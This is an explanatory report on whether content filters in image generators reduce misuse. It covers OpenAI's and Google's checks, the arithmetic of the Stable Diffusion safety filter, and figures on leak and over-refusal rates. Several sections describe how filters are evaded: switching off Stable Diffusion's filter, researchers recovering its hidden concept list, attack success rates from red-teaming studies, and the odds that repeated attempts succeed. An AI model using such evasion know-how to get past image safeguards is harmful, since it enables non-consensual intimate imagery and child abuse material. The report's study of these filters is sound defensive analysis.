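# Do content filters in image generators reduce misuse, or mainly shape public perception?

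## What do image generators refuse to make, and what would it mean for a filter to work?

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written request, or prompt. OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and xAI all offer one. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that OpenAI counts more than 3 billion images a week from its own models. Some users want pictures that hurt somebody, such as a fake nude of a classmate. Companies try to stop them with filters, which are checks, separate from the image model, that block a request or a finished picture. Critics see much of this filtering as a way to protect the company's reputation, while defenders point to the abuse it stops. The two sides often mean different things by a filter "working".

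### From a request to a picture

An image generator is built around a model, a very large mathematical function. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) it acquired during training on captioned pictures. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe how a diffusion model, the kind behind Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E series, makes a picture. The program splits the prompt into short pieces and matches them to visual patterns from training, such as the shapes, colours and textures that went with particular words. It starts from random noise, like the snow on an untuned television, and removes a little at a time, steering each step toward the meaning of the prompt until a clear picture remains. The program composes a new image rather than retrieving a stored photograph, and that image can show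 a scene that never took place.

OpenAI changed the method in March 2025. According to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new generator in its chatbot ChatGPT is autoregressive, which means it predicts each part of a picture from the parts before it. It can also edit photographs. The editing matters more for abuse than the method does, because a model can often draw a celebrity from training alone, but for a private person the user has to supply a photo. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied public requests to Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. They found that sexualized images of real people often came from small successive edits to the clothes, pose or setting in an existing photo.

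Who controls the checks depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can inspect the prompt, any uploaded photo and the finished picture before the user sees it, and can also keep records and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where no company checks the request or the result. The two categories overlap in practice because, as Stability AI (2023) explained to the US Congress, developers can adapt an openly released model and offer it to the public through a hosted application, whose operator can add filters.

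Hosting makes strict filtering possible but does not guarantee it. Grok is a hosted system. Fontana and colleagues estimated that, of some 50,000 conversations in February and March 2026 in which Grok produced an image, about 3% ended in a non-consensual sexualized picture of a real person.

### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are a fair example of the rules. They forbid non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. They also forbid child sexual abuse material (CSAM), "whether or not any portion is AI generated". They prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and using the service for fraud, impersonation, harassment, hate-based violence or attempts to infringe intellectual property.

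Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits many of the same uses. Google also bars sexually explicit content, whether or not it shows a real person, and reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. OpenAI's general policy has no such blanket ban on adult sexual content, but the company said in its 2025 card that it aimed to prevent the ChatGPT generator from producing erotic images.

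Product-specific rules settle many of the harder cases. In that card, OpenAI allowed violence in artistic or fictional settings but tried to prevent photorealistic gore in certain contexts. It permitted hateful symbols for critical or educational purposes and tried to block extremist propaganda. It also added a refusal (a reply declining to make the requested image) whenever a user asks for the style of a living artist.

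Image generators' rules change over time. In 2022, OpenAI rejected all requests to depict public figures. In 2023, its software removed public figures' names from prompts and rewrote branded objects in generic terms, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). By March 2025, the company let users depict adult public figures, who could opt out. A satirical picture of a president might therefore have broken the rules in 2023 but not in 2025, so any measure of how many violations a filter catches depends on the rules at the time.

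Some rules also depend on facts that an image doesn't show. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited users from editing images of a real person without that person's explicit consent, but an edited beach photo looks the same whether or not its subject agreed to the edit.

### Who is harmed

NCII harms the person in the picture even if every viewer knows that it is fake. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats from generative AI, says that "the generated artifact is itself the harm". Victims may also have to prove that the image is fake and pursue copies as they reappear on other sites. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, notes that exposing the fake may not restore the victim's standing in a community, because people often keep their first emotional reaction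 to a picture.

The targets include private individuals as well as celebrities. In the Grok sample, Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7% of the people depicted as private individuals and 80.9% as feminine-presenting, and 85.9% of the abusive conversations concerned only one person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% reported that someone had generated intimate imagery of them without consent.

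Ó Ciardha and colleagues list several kinds of CSAM victims: children whom an offender knows and depicts, survivors of past abuse whose images offenders rework, and children whom offenders blackmail with fabricated pictures. Police may also lose time on synthetic images while they search for a child in danger. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that even images of a wholly invented child, which some people say have no victim, may normalize abuse and draw new people into offending, though they present some of these harms as potential rather than measured.

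Deceptive pictures do harm mostly because people believe them. A fake photo of a politician taking a bribe harms the politician and also the viewers who believe it and act on it. Much of that harm disappears if viewers learn in time that the picture is synthetic. A label that reads "made with AI" can therefore limit the harm from a political fake, but it does very little for someone in a fake nude. Blackmail falls between these cases because the victim knows the image is false but pays because other people might believe it, or might simply look at it.

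Hateful images harm the group they demean, and extremists can use them to recruit. The person at risk from gore is often a viewer who did not ask to see it. Imitation of protected work is mainly an economic problem, because an artist or rights holder may lose income and control to copies that nobody paid for. A single overall score for a filter does not distinguish between these groups of people.

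### Two launches in 2022

The dispute took its current form in 2022, when two companies released similar technology in opposite ways. In the spring, OpenAI showed DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It admitted more people in stages and dropped the waiting list in September, when more than 1.5 million people were using the system, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). OpenAI kept the model's weights on its own computers. In July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) listed the restrictions. The company rejected uploads containing realistic faces, blocked violent, adult and political content, had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and monitored use with software and staff.

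During the early preview, OpenAI reported that less than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. That comes to fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 images. The figure excludes unflagged violations, and it covers a small group of invited users whom OpenAI had asked not to share photorealistic faces.

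Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, which the programmer Willison (2022) wrote that week, said the program resembled DALL·E with one crucial difference: "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a good enough graphics card could download the weights and run them at home. Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, mentioned two precautions: a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a filter, "included by default" in the software package, whose settings users could readily adjust. Stability AI said the filter was meant to remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user". That is sensible for users who want to avoid unwelcome images, but in a case of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), the user wants an image that someone else does not want made.

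Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, compared the misuse of DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They knew of no evidence that anyone had used DALL·E 2 at scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people, although researchers got some sexual images past its safeguards. Anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion could easily switch off its filter, and altered versions of the model became effective tools for making NCII. The first victims were mostly celebrities, but within months new techniques for fine-tuning (further training that changes what a model can produce) let users target anyone who had a few photos online.

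The contrast between the two launches is weak evidence that filters themselves reduce misuse. OpenAI had also cleaned its training data, kept the model's weights private, monitored its users and suspended accounts, and any of these may explain DALL·E 2's record as well as the filter does. The launches show only that a filter users could remove did not prevent abuse by those who wanted to commit it.

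### Four claims about a filter

People who say that a filter "works" may mean any of four things:

1. The filter catches most violating images.
2. The product puts out fewer violating images.
3. Fewer people in the world suffer harm.
4. The company, or AI safety as a field, looks better.

The usual measure of how well a filter catches violations is recall, the share of violating images that it stops. A filter could reach perfect recall by blocking everything, so a fair test also counts over-refusals, which are blocked requests that the maker's own rules allow.

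How many violating pictures a product releases depends on the filter's recall, how many people try to make them, and what the model produces when they do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a generator released in September 2026, provides figures that roughly separate the effect of the checks from that of the model. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce violating pictures. With the larger of its two models, 77.0% of attempts produced something harmless, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have given the user a violating picture. Excluding the harmless results, the checks stopped about 95% of attempts. This only approximates recall, because some of the blocked prompts might also have led to harmless pictures.

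OpenAI cautions that these prompts do not represent everyday traffic, so multiplying 1.09% by 3 billion would not give a valid estimate of the weekly number of violating images. But even if only one image in a million broke the rules, a service of that size would produce 3,000 violating images a week.

A filter can greatly reduce a product's harmful output while barely reducing harm in the world. Suppose a hypothetical hosted generator with no filter makes 10,000 fake nudes of real people a month, one per request. Its maker then installs a filter with a recall of 95%, which blocks 9,500 of those requests and cuts the product's harmful output by 95%, to 500 pictures. But suppose 9,400 of the blocked users make their pictures with a nudify tool instead, an app or site that turns an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. The world then gets 9,900 new fake nudes that month, and the filter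 has prevented 100.

Researchers call this movement of misuse to another tool "displacement." If *d* is the share of blocked requests that succeed elsewhere, the monthly total in the example is 500 + 9,500 × *d*. If *d* is 99%, the filter prevents only 95 pictures a month. If *d* is 10%, the total falls to 1,450, and the filter prevents 8,550 pictures with the same recall. Testing the filter cannot measure *d*, because *d* depends on how determined users are and how easily they can find another tool.

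Even the number of pictures is only an indirect measure of harm. If the people who give up are merely curious and those who persist intend to send the picture round a school, as may be the case, harm falls by less than the count suggests. Measurements can also understate a filter's benefit. A filter with mediocre recall might prevent a good deal of suffering if it discourages teenagers who would never have looked for a second tool.

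Data on this point are poor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of the evidence on harm from fake content comes from databases of reported incidents rather than systematic measurement, and victims often do not report. Companies can measure recall and output on their own systems, and they publish those figures. A company that reports a low rate of violating images and a critic who says nudify tools are thriving may therefore both be right.

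Reputation can improve whatever happens to the other three. A journalist who is refused an image and writes that the safeguards held has helped the company, but has learned nothing about where refused users go. The third and fourth claims can both be true, since a company that installs a filter purely to avoid a scandal may still prevent a great deal of abuse. Critics who call filters "safety theater", a visible precaution that reassures people without making them much safer, assert the fourth claim and deny the third.

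## How does a filter in an image generator decide what to block?

A filter applies a company's written rules to each request or picture to decide whether to block it. OpenAI and Google now use large AI models for much of this work, and they publish only an outline of how the checks work. The filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 was much cruder, but its code is public, so anyone can trace the calculation from picture to decision.

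### One request through a hosted system

If someone uploads a holiday photo of a colleague to ChatGPT and asks for a version with fewer clothes, the request has to pass the checks described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and its card for version 2.5, from September.

The first filter, called a prompt check, reads the request before the image model runs. In April, OpenAI used classifiers for this, programs that sort an input into categories, usually by giving it a score for each one. In September, OpenAI described policy checks by a large language model, the kind of model that writes ChatGPT's replies. If the check finds a violation, the system refuses the request without running the image model.

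The wording of a prompt is often not enough to tell whether a request is abusive. A request to change someone's outfit is ordinary work for a clothing shop, but it may be the start of abuse if the attached photo shows a colleague. OpenAI therefore uses a separate model, which it calls a safety reasoning model, to check everything that goes into the image generator, including uploaded photos. The company trained this model to handle text and images together and to reason about OpenAI's content policies. The September card describes an additional analysis of the photo and prompt together, meant to detect malicious edits.

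OpenAI also checks uploads for CSAM using hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Hash matching can't recognize a new image, so the company also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, which estimates whether an unfamiliar image is abusive.

If nothing has stopped the request, the model draws the picture. Version 2.0 introduced a "thinking" mode, which reasons before drawing and can also search the web. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so a user who asks for a gory battle might get a bloodless one. This training is separate from the filters, but it leaves them less to catch. In OpenAI's April tests, prompts designed to produce violating pictures did so 22.0% of the time in standard mode and 6.7% of the time in thinking mode.

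The last filter, the output check, examines the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI uses the safety reasoning model here too. The output check can stop a harmful picture that came from a harmless-sounding prompt, but it can also miss pictures that the prompt check would catch. In the standard mode, OpenAI's output check missed 87 violating test pictures, and the prompt check caught 60 of those.

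All of these checks deal with one request at a time. Thirty similar attempts by one user in an evening are better evidence of bad intent than any single attempt, but seeing them together requires reviewing the whole account. Staff can't look at every picture to do this. People were making 4 billion images a week, or about 6,600 a second, with OpenAI's products when it released version 2.6 in November, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The April and September cards describe automated systems that work with human reviewers, and suspensions for some users who show a pattern of misuse. The cards give details only for biological misuse, such as a diagram that might help a novice make a toxin.

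OpenAI has published more of its procedure for child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that when someone tries to find such material, ChatGPT now shows a warning that explains the consequences and points to sources of help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

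### The controls Google gives developers

Google runs a similar set of checks on the image models it offers to software developers, and its documentation describes more of the settings. Google distinguishes between a refusal, which the model gives in words, and a block by a filter, which sends the developer's program a code for the reason. Counting only the blocks therefore underestimates how often the system declines to make an image.

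The codes also show that Google's filters check both the prompt and the finished image for sexual, violent and hateful content, but check only the prompt for vulgar language and personal information, such as a home address. There is a separate category for photorealistic pictures of celebrities, but none for private individuals. The system can also block any person or face if the developer's settings don't allow them, which protects private individuals but blocks harmless portraits too.

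Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three levels of strictness for Imagen, one of the company's image models. The middle level is the default, and Google warns that the loosest may let through more objectionable content. Developers can't change everything themselves, and Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* tells those who want to modify a threshold to contact their account team.

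Google takes a different approach with Gemini, its family of models for text and images, by leaving the adjustable filters off unless a developer turns them on. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the company does this because it considers the model's own behaviour safe enough for most uses. Protections against the worst harms, including child exploitation, are always on, and developers cannot modify them, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

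Gemini's adjustable filters block content based on the probability that it is unsafe rather than its severity. A mildly but unmistakably lewd cartoon can therefore get a higher score than an ambiguous picture that might show something terrible. A developer who blocks only high-probability content will let through some uncertain cases at every level of severity.

### The arithmetic of the Stable Diffusion filter

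The developers of Stable Diffusion's filter did not document how it worked. In CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the description that accompanies the filter online, most fields read "More information needed". Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the method by reading the code and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

The filter is purely an output check. It uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts a picture into a vector, in this case a list of 768 numbers, and it can convert a word or phrase into a vector of the same length. Because of how OpenAI trained CLIP, the vector for a picture of a dog tends to point in roughly the same direction as the vector for the word "dog". The filter measures the agreement between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them:

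cos(*v*, *c*) = (*v* · *c*) / (|*v*| |*c*|)

Here *v* is the vector for the picture and *c* is the vector for a phrase. To get *v* · *c*, the program multiplies each number in *v* by the number in the same position in *c* and adds up the results. The length of each vector, |*v*| or |*c*|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

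The developers stored 17 concept vectors, *c*₁ to *c*₁₇, each with its own threshold *t*ᵢ between 0.18 and 0.22. The program compares the picture with all of them and blocks it if

cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ for at least one *i*.

The filter blocks a picture that matches any one of its 17 concepts. The user gets a black rectangle and a message suggesting they try again with a different prompt, and the filter keeps no record of who made the request.

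The developers also stored three "special care" vectors, all for phrases that describe children. If a picture matches one of these, the program lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, which makes the picture easier to block, but the match alone does not block it. The pseudocode in the appendix to Rando and colleagues' paper has this adjustment backwards. The paper's main text agrees with the actual code, which the programmer Boykis reproduces in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*.

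An invented example with three numbers in each vector, instead of 768, shows how the rule works. The first number stands for bare skin, the second for the presence of a child, and the third for everything else in the picture. (The numbers in a real CLIP vector don't have such clear meanings.) The concept "nudity" is (1, 0, 0), with a threshold of 0.20, and the special-care concept "child" is (0, 1, 0), with a threshold of 0.19. The filter receives two pictures of people in swimsuits, one of an adult and one of a child.

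| | Adult | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Picture's vector | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 5) |
| Length of the vector | √26 ≈ 5.10 | √27 ≈ 5.20 |
| Similarity to "nudity" | 1 / 5.10 ≈ 0.196 | 1 / 5.20 ≈ 0.192 |
| Similarity to "child" | 0 | 1 / 5.20 ≈ 0.192 |
| Threshold for "nudity" | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 |
| Result | Shown | Blocked |

The child's picture is slightly less similar to "nudity" than the adult's, but the filter blocks it because the special-care match lowered the threshold. Both pictures may be harmless. The developers accepted that the filter would block more harmless pictures of children so that it would miss fewer harmful ones.

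### Recovering the hidden list

Anyone could read the 17 stored vectors in the code, but the developers didn't publish the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases by running a long list of likely words through CLIP and looking for vectors that matched the stored ones. The computation took about a minute on a rented graphics card. It identified 15 phrases exactly, and the researchers made close guesses at the other two. They later learned that LAION, the organization behind the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, had already put a plain list of the concepts online without explaining what it was for. The list confirmed that their search had worked.

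All 17 concepts referred to sex or nudity, and none to violence, gore or hatred, so the filter could not block a picture for showing a murder. The special-care concepts only lowered the thresholds for the sexual concepts, so they didn't help even when the murder victim was a child. The filter also didn't check whether a picture showed a real person. It might well block a fake nude of a classmate, but only because of the nudity, just as it would block a nude of an invented adult.

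The filter also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of the 15 results. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. It blocked the Trump pictures because CLIP placed them close to the filter's concept "nsfw" ("not safe for work"). CLIP learned from captions on the web, so the association may come from people who labelled pictures of Trump "nsfw" as a joke or a comment, but the researchers did not trace its source.

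Fifteen attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a filter with no rule about politicians can still treat one politician differently from another. The developers could not have discovered this by rereading their list. Boykis, who had worked on content moderation, was similarly surprised when the filter blacked out a harmless picture of dolphins.

### Why the threshold matters

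The programmers noted in a comment in the filter's code, next to the number that shifts the thresholds, that a stronger filter comes "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images". The same is true of any filter that works by scoring pictures. Violating pictures usually score higher than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. A medical photograph may score higher than a badly lit pornographic image, and then no threshold can allow the photograph and block the pornography.

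Imagine a filter that gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and a batch of 10,000 harmless pictures and 100 violating ones. The results at three thresholds might look like this:

| Block scores above | Violating pictures stopped (of 100) | Harmless pictures blocked (of 10,000) | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 100 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 500 | 16% |

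Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 25 more violating pictures and blocks 90 more harmless ones, or fewer than four wrongful blocks for each violation stopped. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 stops only 10 more violations and wrongly blocks 400 more pictures, or 40 for each violation stopped. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on the kind of picture. Most people would probably accept 40 wrongful blocks to prevent one fake nude of a real child, but few would accept them to prevent one overly bloody picture of a zombie. So it makes sense for a company to set a separate threshold for each category, and for Google to let developers adjust other protections but not those for child safety.

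The last column shows why users commonly complain of being blocked when they have done nothing wrong. At the lowest threshold, the filter blocks only 5% of harmless pictures, but 84% of the pictures it blocks are harmless, because harmless pictures are far more numerous. At OpenAI's scale, wrongly blocking even one picture in a thousand would affect about 4 million pictures a week.

Some companies let their customers choose the threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free service that checks text and images and returns a yes-or-no result along with a score for each category of harm. A children's app can use these scores to block content at a lower threshold than an art site would.

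Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, a company needs a classifier whose scores separate the two groups of pictures better. OpenAI reported such an improvement in November 2026, when it released its own CSAM classifier. According to Newsroom America, the company estimated from a test on user uploads that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse, which matters to the people who have to review every flagged image.

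### What a reasoning model adds to a fixed list

A filter that checks pictures against a list of concepts can detect a swastika but not why it is there, so it would have to treat a history poster, which OpenAI's rules allow, the same way as a recruitment poster. A model that is also given the request and the policy's exceptions can, at least in principle, tell the two apart. It can also handle combinations whose parts might each pass alone, such as the colleague's photo and the request to remove clothes. In the April card, OpenAI described its safety reasoning model as trained to reason about content policies, and in September it added the intent behind the prompt to that description.

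Intent is hard to establish, though, because the model has only the words and pictures the user supplies, and users can lie. A reasoning model can look for signs of malice in the wording or refuse any sexualized edit of a real person, but it can't check a user's claim that the person agreed.

In the system card for GPT-5, a language model, OpenAI argued that complying or refusing based on the user's intent works poorly for some requests, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would help an attacker. The company began training its models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, a method it calls safe completions. The thinking mode of its image generator uses the same method. It works well for a battle scene, which can be made less bloody. It helps less when a user asks to undress a colleague in a photo, because the only safe version would be nearly the same as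 the original photo.

A reasoning model is also harder for outsiders to check. With Stable Diffusion's filter, Rando and colleagues could name the concept that blocked the Trump pictures and calculate how far each one exceeded the threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with a picture its safety reasoning model has blocked. Neither card compares the reasoning model with a simpler classifier on the same pictures, so it is unclear how much of the system's performance comes from the reasoning.

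### Should the rules be secret?

Companies tell users what they forbid, but they rarely publish the details of their filters, such as the thresholds or the instructions that a reasoning model follows. The usual argument for secrecy is that someone who knew the exact limits could stay just within them. Secrecy does offer some protection on a hosted system, because outsiders have to find the limits by trial and error, and every attempt leaves a record that may lead to the loss of their account.

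Stable Diffusion's developers gave Rando and colleagues a different reason for hiding the phrases, which was to spare users from explicit language. The researchers thought this was a fair point but that the harm from secrecy outweighed it. The filter ignored violence, but this was undocumented, so developers who built apps on Stable Diffusion had no reason to add their own check. Rando and colleagues also warned that a hidden list could be used for censorship. The arithmetic isn't limited to nudity, and a vector for a banned political slogan would look like any other row of numbers.

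Their broader argument comes from computer security, where engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. The comparison with image filters is imperfect, because a good cipher's security depends on a key that the owner can keep secret and replace, and a filter has no key. If a company published a full account of what its filter misses, abusers could use it as a guide until somebody improved the filter. That is a reasonable case for withholding some details of hosted filters. It doesn't apply to Stable Diffusion's filter, because people could download it, study it for as long as they liked and remove it, and recovering its hidden list took about a minute.

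A company can publish its filter's error rates without explaining how to make it fail, but few have done so for filters that detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers that look for new CSAM, and argues that with so few sellers and buyers, the makers have little incentive to show how well their products work. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, add that companies fear criticism and even liability if they admit to failing to detect abused children.

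OpenAI broke with this practice when it published a detailed card for its new classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed. Other makers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better. An organization that uses OpenAI's classifier can take the gap into account when it chooses a threshold or decides which images a person should review.

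OpenAI did not release the classifier itself to everyone. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an announcement from a partner that makes free safety software, explains that organizations must apply for access and need a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organization that collects such reports. A small website can therefore read how often the classifier fails before relying on it, but an abuser can't simply download a copy and test pictures against it in private.

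## How often do filters miss harmful images, and how often do they block harmless ones?

In its April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI published separate error rates for its prompt check and its output check. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures that break its rules, and the system's standard mode made 3,112 pictures from them. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus of its judgements was that 685 pictures broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 each check would have stopped.

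### How much the second check adds

The output check caught 598 of the 685 violating pictures (87.3%), and the prompt check caught 529 (77.2%). Between them they caught 658, so 27 would have reached the user. Adding 598 and 529 counts the pictures that both checks caught twice, so the number caught by both is

598 + 529 − 658 = 469.

The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
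|---|---|---|---|
| Output check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Output check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

A second check helps most if it fails on different pictures from the first. The prompt check missed 156 of the 685 pictures overall. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the output check's mistakes, it would also have missed that share of the 87 pictures that the output check let through:

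87 × 156 / 685 ≈ 20.

It missed 27 pictures, seven more than expected if the two checks failed independently, though that difference is close to what chance could produce. Some shared failures would be unsurprising, since neither check can verify consent.

### Why recall fell in thinking mode

OpenAI ran the same prompts through the thinking mode. The first run produced so few violations that the company had to repeat the prompts to measure the checks properly. Of the resulting 6,944 pictures, 464 (6.7%) broke the rules. The output check caught 357 of these, the prompt check caught 222, and together they caught 406. They missed the other 58, or 12.5%, compared with 3.9% in standard mode.

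Hostile prompts gave the user a violating picture about equally often in both modes, in 27 of 3,112 cases (0.87%) in standard mode and 58 of 6,944 (0.84%) in thinking mode. This was true even though the filters' recall was much lower in thinking mode.

The thinking model had probably already turned the blatant requests into harmless pictures, which left the checks with a smaller and harder set. The prompt check's recall fell furthest, from 77.2% to 47.8%, as one would expect if the remaining prompts sounded more innocent. OpenAI didn't test this explanation. The two checks showed almost no tendency to fail together in this mode, since independent mistakes would have left about 56 misses, close to the actual number.

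Recall is a poor way to compare two products. A company could raise its filter's recall by training the image model less carefully, because the model would produce more of the obvious violations that a filter catches easily.

### The September results

In OpenAI's September test of Images 2.5, the larger model, Sunburst, showed a violating picture for 1.09% of hostile prompts, and the smaller one, Flare, for 1.41%. The older Images 2.0 did so for 1.64% of the same prompts. OpenAI checked whether chance could explain the differences using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where two models had different outcomes. None of the differences was statistically significant, either overall or in any single category. The new models may be safer than the old one, but these results don't establish that.

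The categories differ a good deal. These are the results for Sunburst in six of them, with a last column calculated from the card's figures:

| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown | Share stopped, leaving out harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
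| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

Only about a tenth of the sexual prompts ended in a harmless picture, so the system relied almost entirely on blocking them, which it did very reliably. Prompts about wrongdoing, such as requests for help with a crime, got past the checks much more often. This may be because nudity is visible in the picture, while the danger of a diagram depends on whether its instructions would work.

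Violating pictures got through on 2.07% of sexual prompts with Images 2.0 and 0.52% with the newer model, Sunburst. Those percentages fit a set of only 193 prompts, so the fourfold drop would be from four pictures to one. The rate for extremism fell from 2.56% to zero, which would be a drop from one picture to none on 39 prompts.

OpenAI gives no separate figure for fake nudes of real people. It lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to trick the system. Sunburst showed a violating picture 1.64% of the time in that category.

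### The limits of a company's own test

OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors, that results for the smaller categories are less precise, and that the findings apply only to one fixed set of prompts and one configuration of the safeguards. Images 2.0 showed violating pictures for 0.87% of prompts in the April card and 1.64% in the September card. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the simplest explanation is that it used different prompts. A leak rate depends on the difficulty of the test as well as the quality of the filter, so readers can't compare the figures from two cards.

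Grading errors could also make the published number of misses too low. A violating picture that the grader labels harmless is left out of the count of 685, so it can't be counted as a miss. In April the grader labeled 2,427 pictures from the standard mode harmless. If 1% of those labels were wrong, about 24 more violating pictures would belong in the total. If the filters missed them too, the true number of misses would be nearly twice the published one. The filters could easily have missed them if they tend to make the same mistakes as the grader, which enforces the same company's policies.

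OpenAI also doesn't say in either card how many test prompts came with an uploaded photo, so the results may reveal little about fake nudes of private individuals.

Outside tests have produced much lower safety rates than companies' own tests. *A Safety Report*, a January 2026 comparison of several companies' models, rated 52% of the results from Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% of those from ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 as safe. OpenAI's figure for Images 2.0 was about 99%, but the two tests used different prompts and different standards for what counts as safe, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's filters are better or that its test was too easy. Many of the failures in the outside test were violent or disturbing pictures, which some companies' rules partly allow.

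Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate evasion of filters in *RISE*. They found that attacks with reported success rates of up to about 30% had rates near zero on hosted products when people checked the images. Their own method, with three tries per prompt, succeeded for 13% of prompts on DALL·E 3 and 3% on OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.

### What a 1% leak means for someone who keeps trying

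Someone who wants a particular picture doesn't have to stop at the first refusal. If each attempt has a 1.09% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.0109)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.42.

After 100 tries, the chance of getting past the filter at least once is about 67%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Someone who repeats a prompt that the filter reliably blocks will keep failing, but someone who learns from each refusal may have a better than 42% chance of success.

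The same formula shows that closing an account early can lower the chance of success more than a large improvement in the filters. If the company improves its filters enough to halve the leak rate, the chance of success in 50 tries falls from 42% to 24%. If it instead leaves the filters alone but closes the account after ten tries, the chance falls to 10%.

Suspending an account helps less if the person can open another one or if the company is slow to notice the pattern of attempts. In the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts lead to a suspension or how many accounts it has suspended.

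### Measuring misses on a live service

A company can count the violations in a laboratory test and see how many its filter caught, but nobody knows the total on a live service because nobody reviews the billions of pictures that passed. Precision, the share of flagged pictures that actually break the rules, is much easier to measure because reviewers need to check only the flagged ones.

Early results for OpenAI's new CSAM classifier show the difference between precision and recall. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Neither figure measures how much abuse material the classifier missed. The second doesn't measure precision either, because a company may not ban everyone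 whose picture broke the rules. A third partner, SafetyKit, reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. That figure measures recall, but only for one kind of material.

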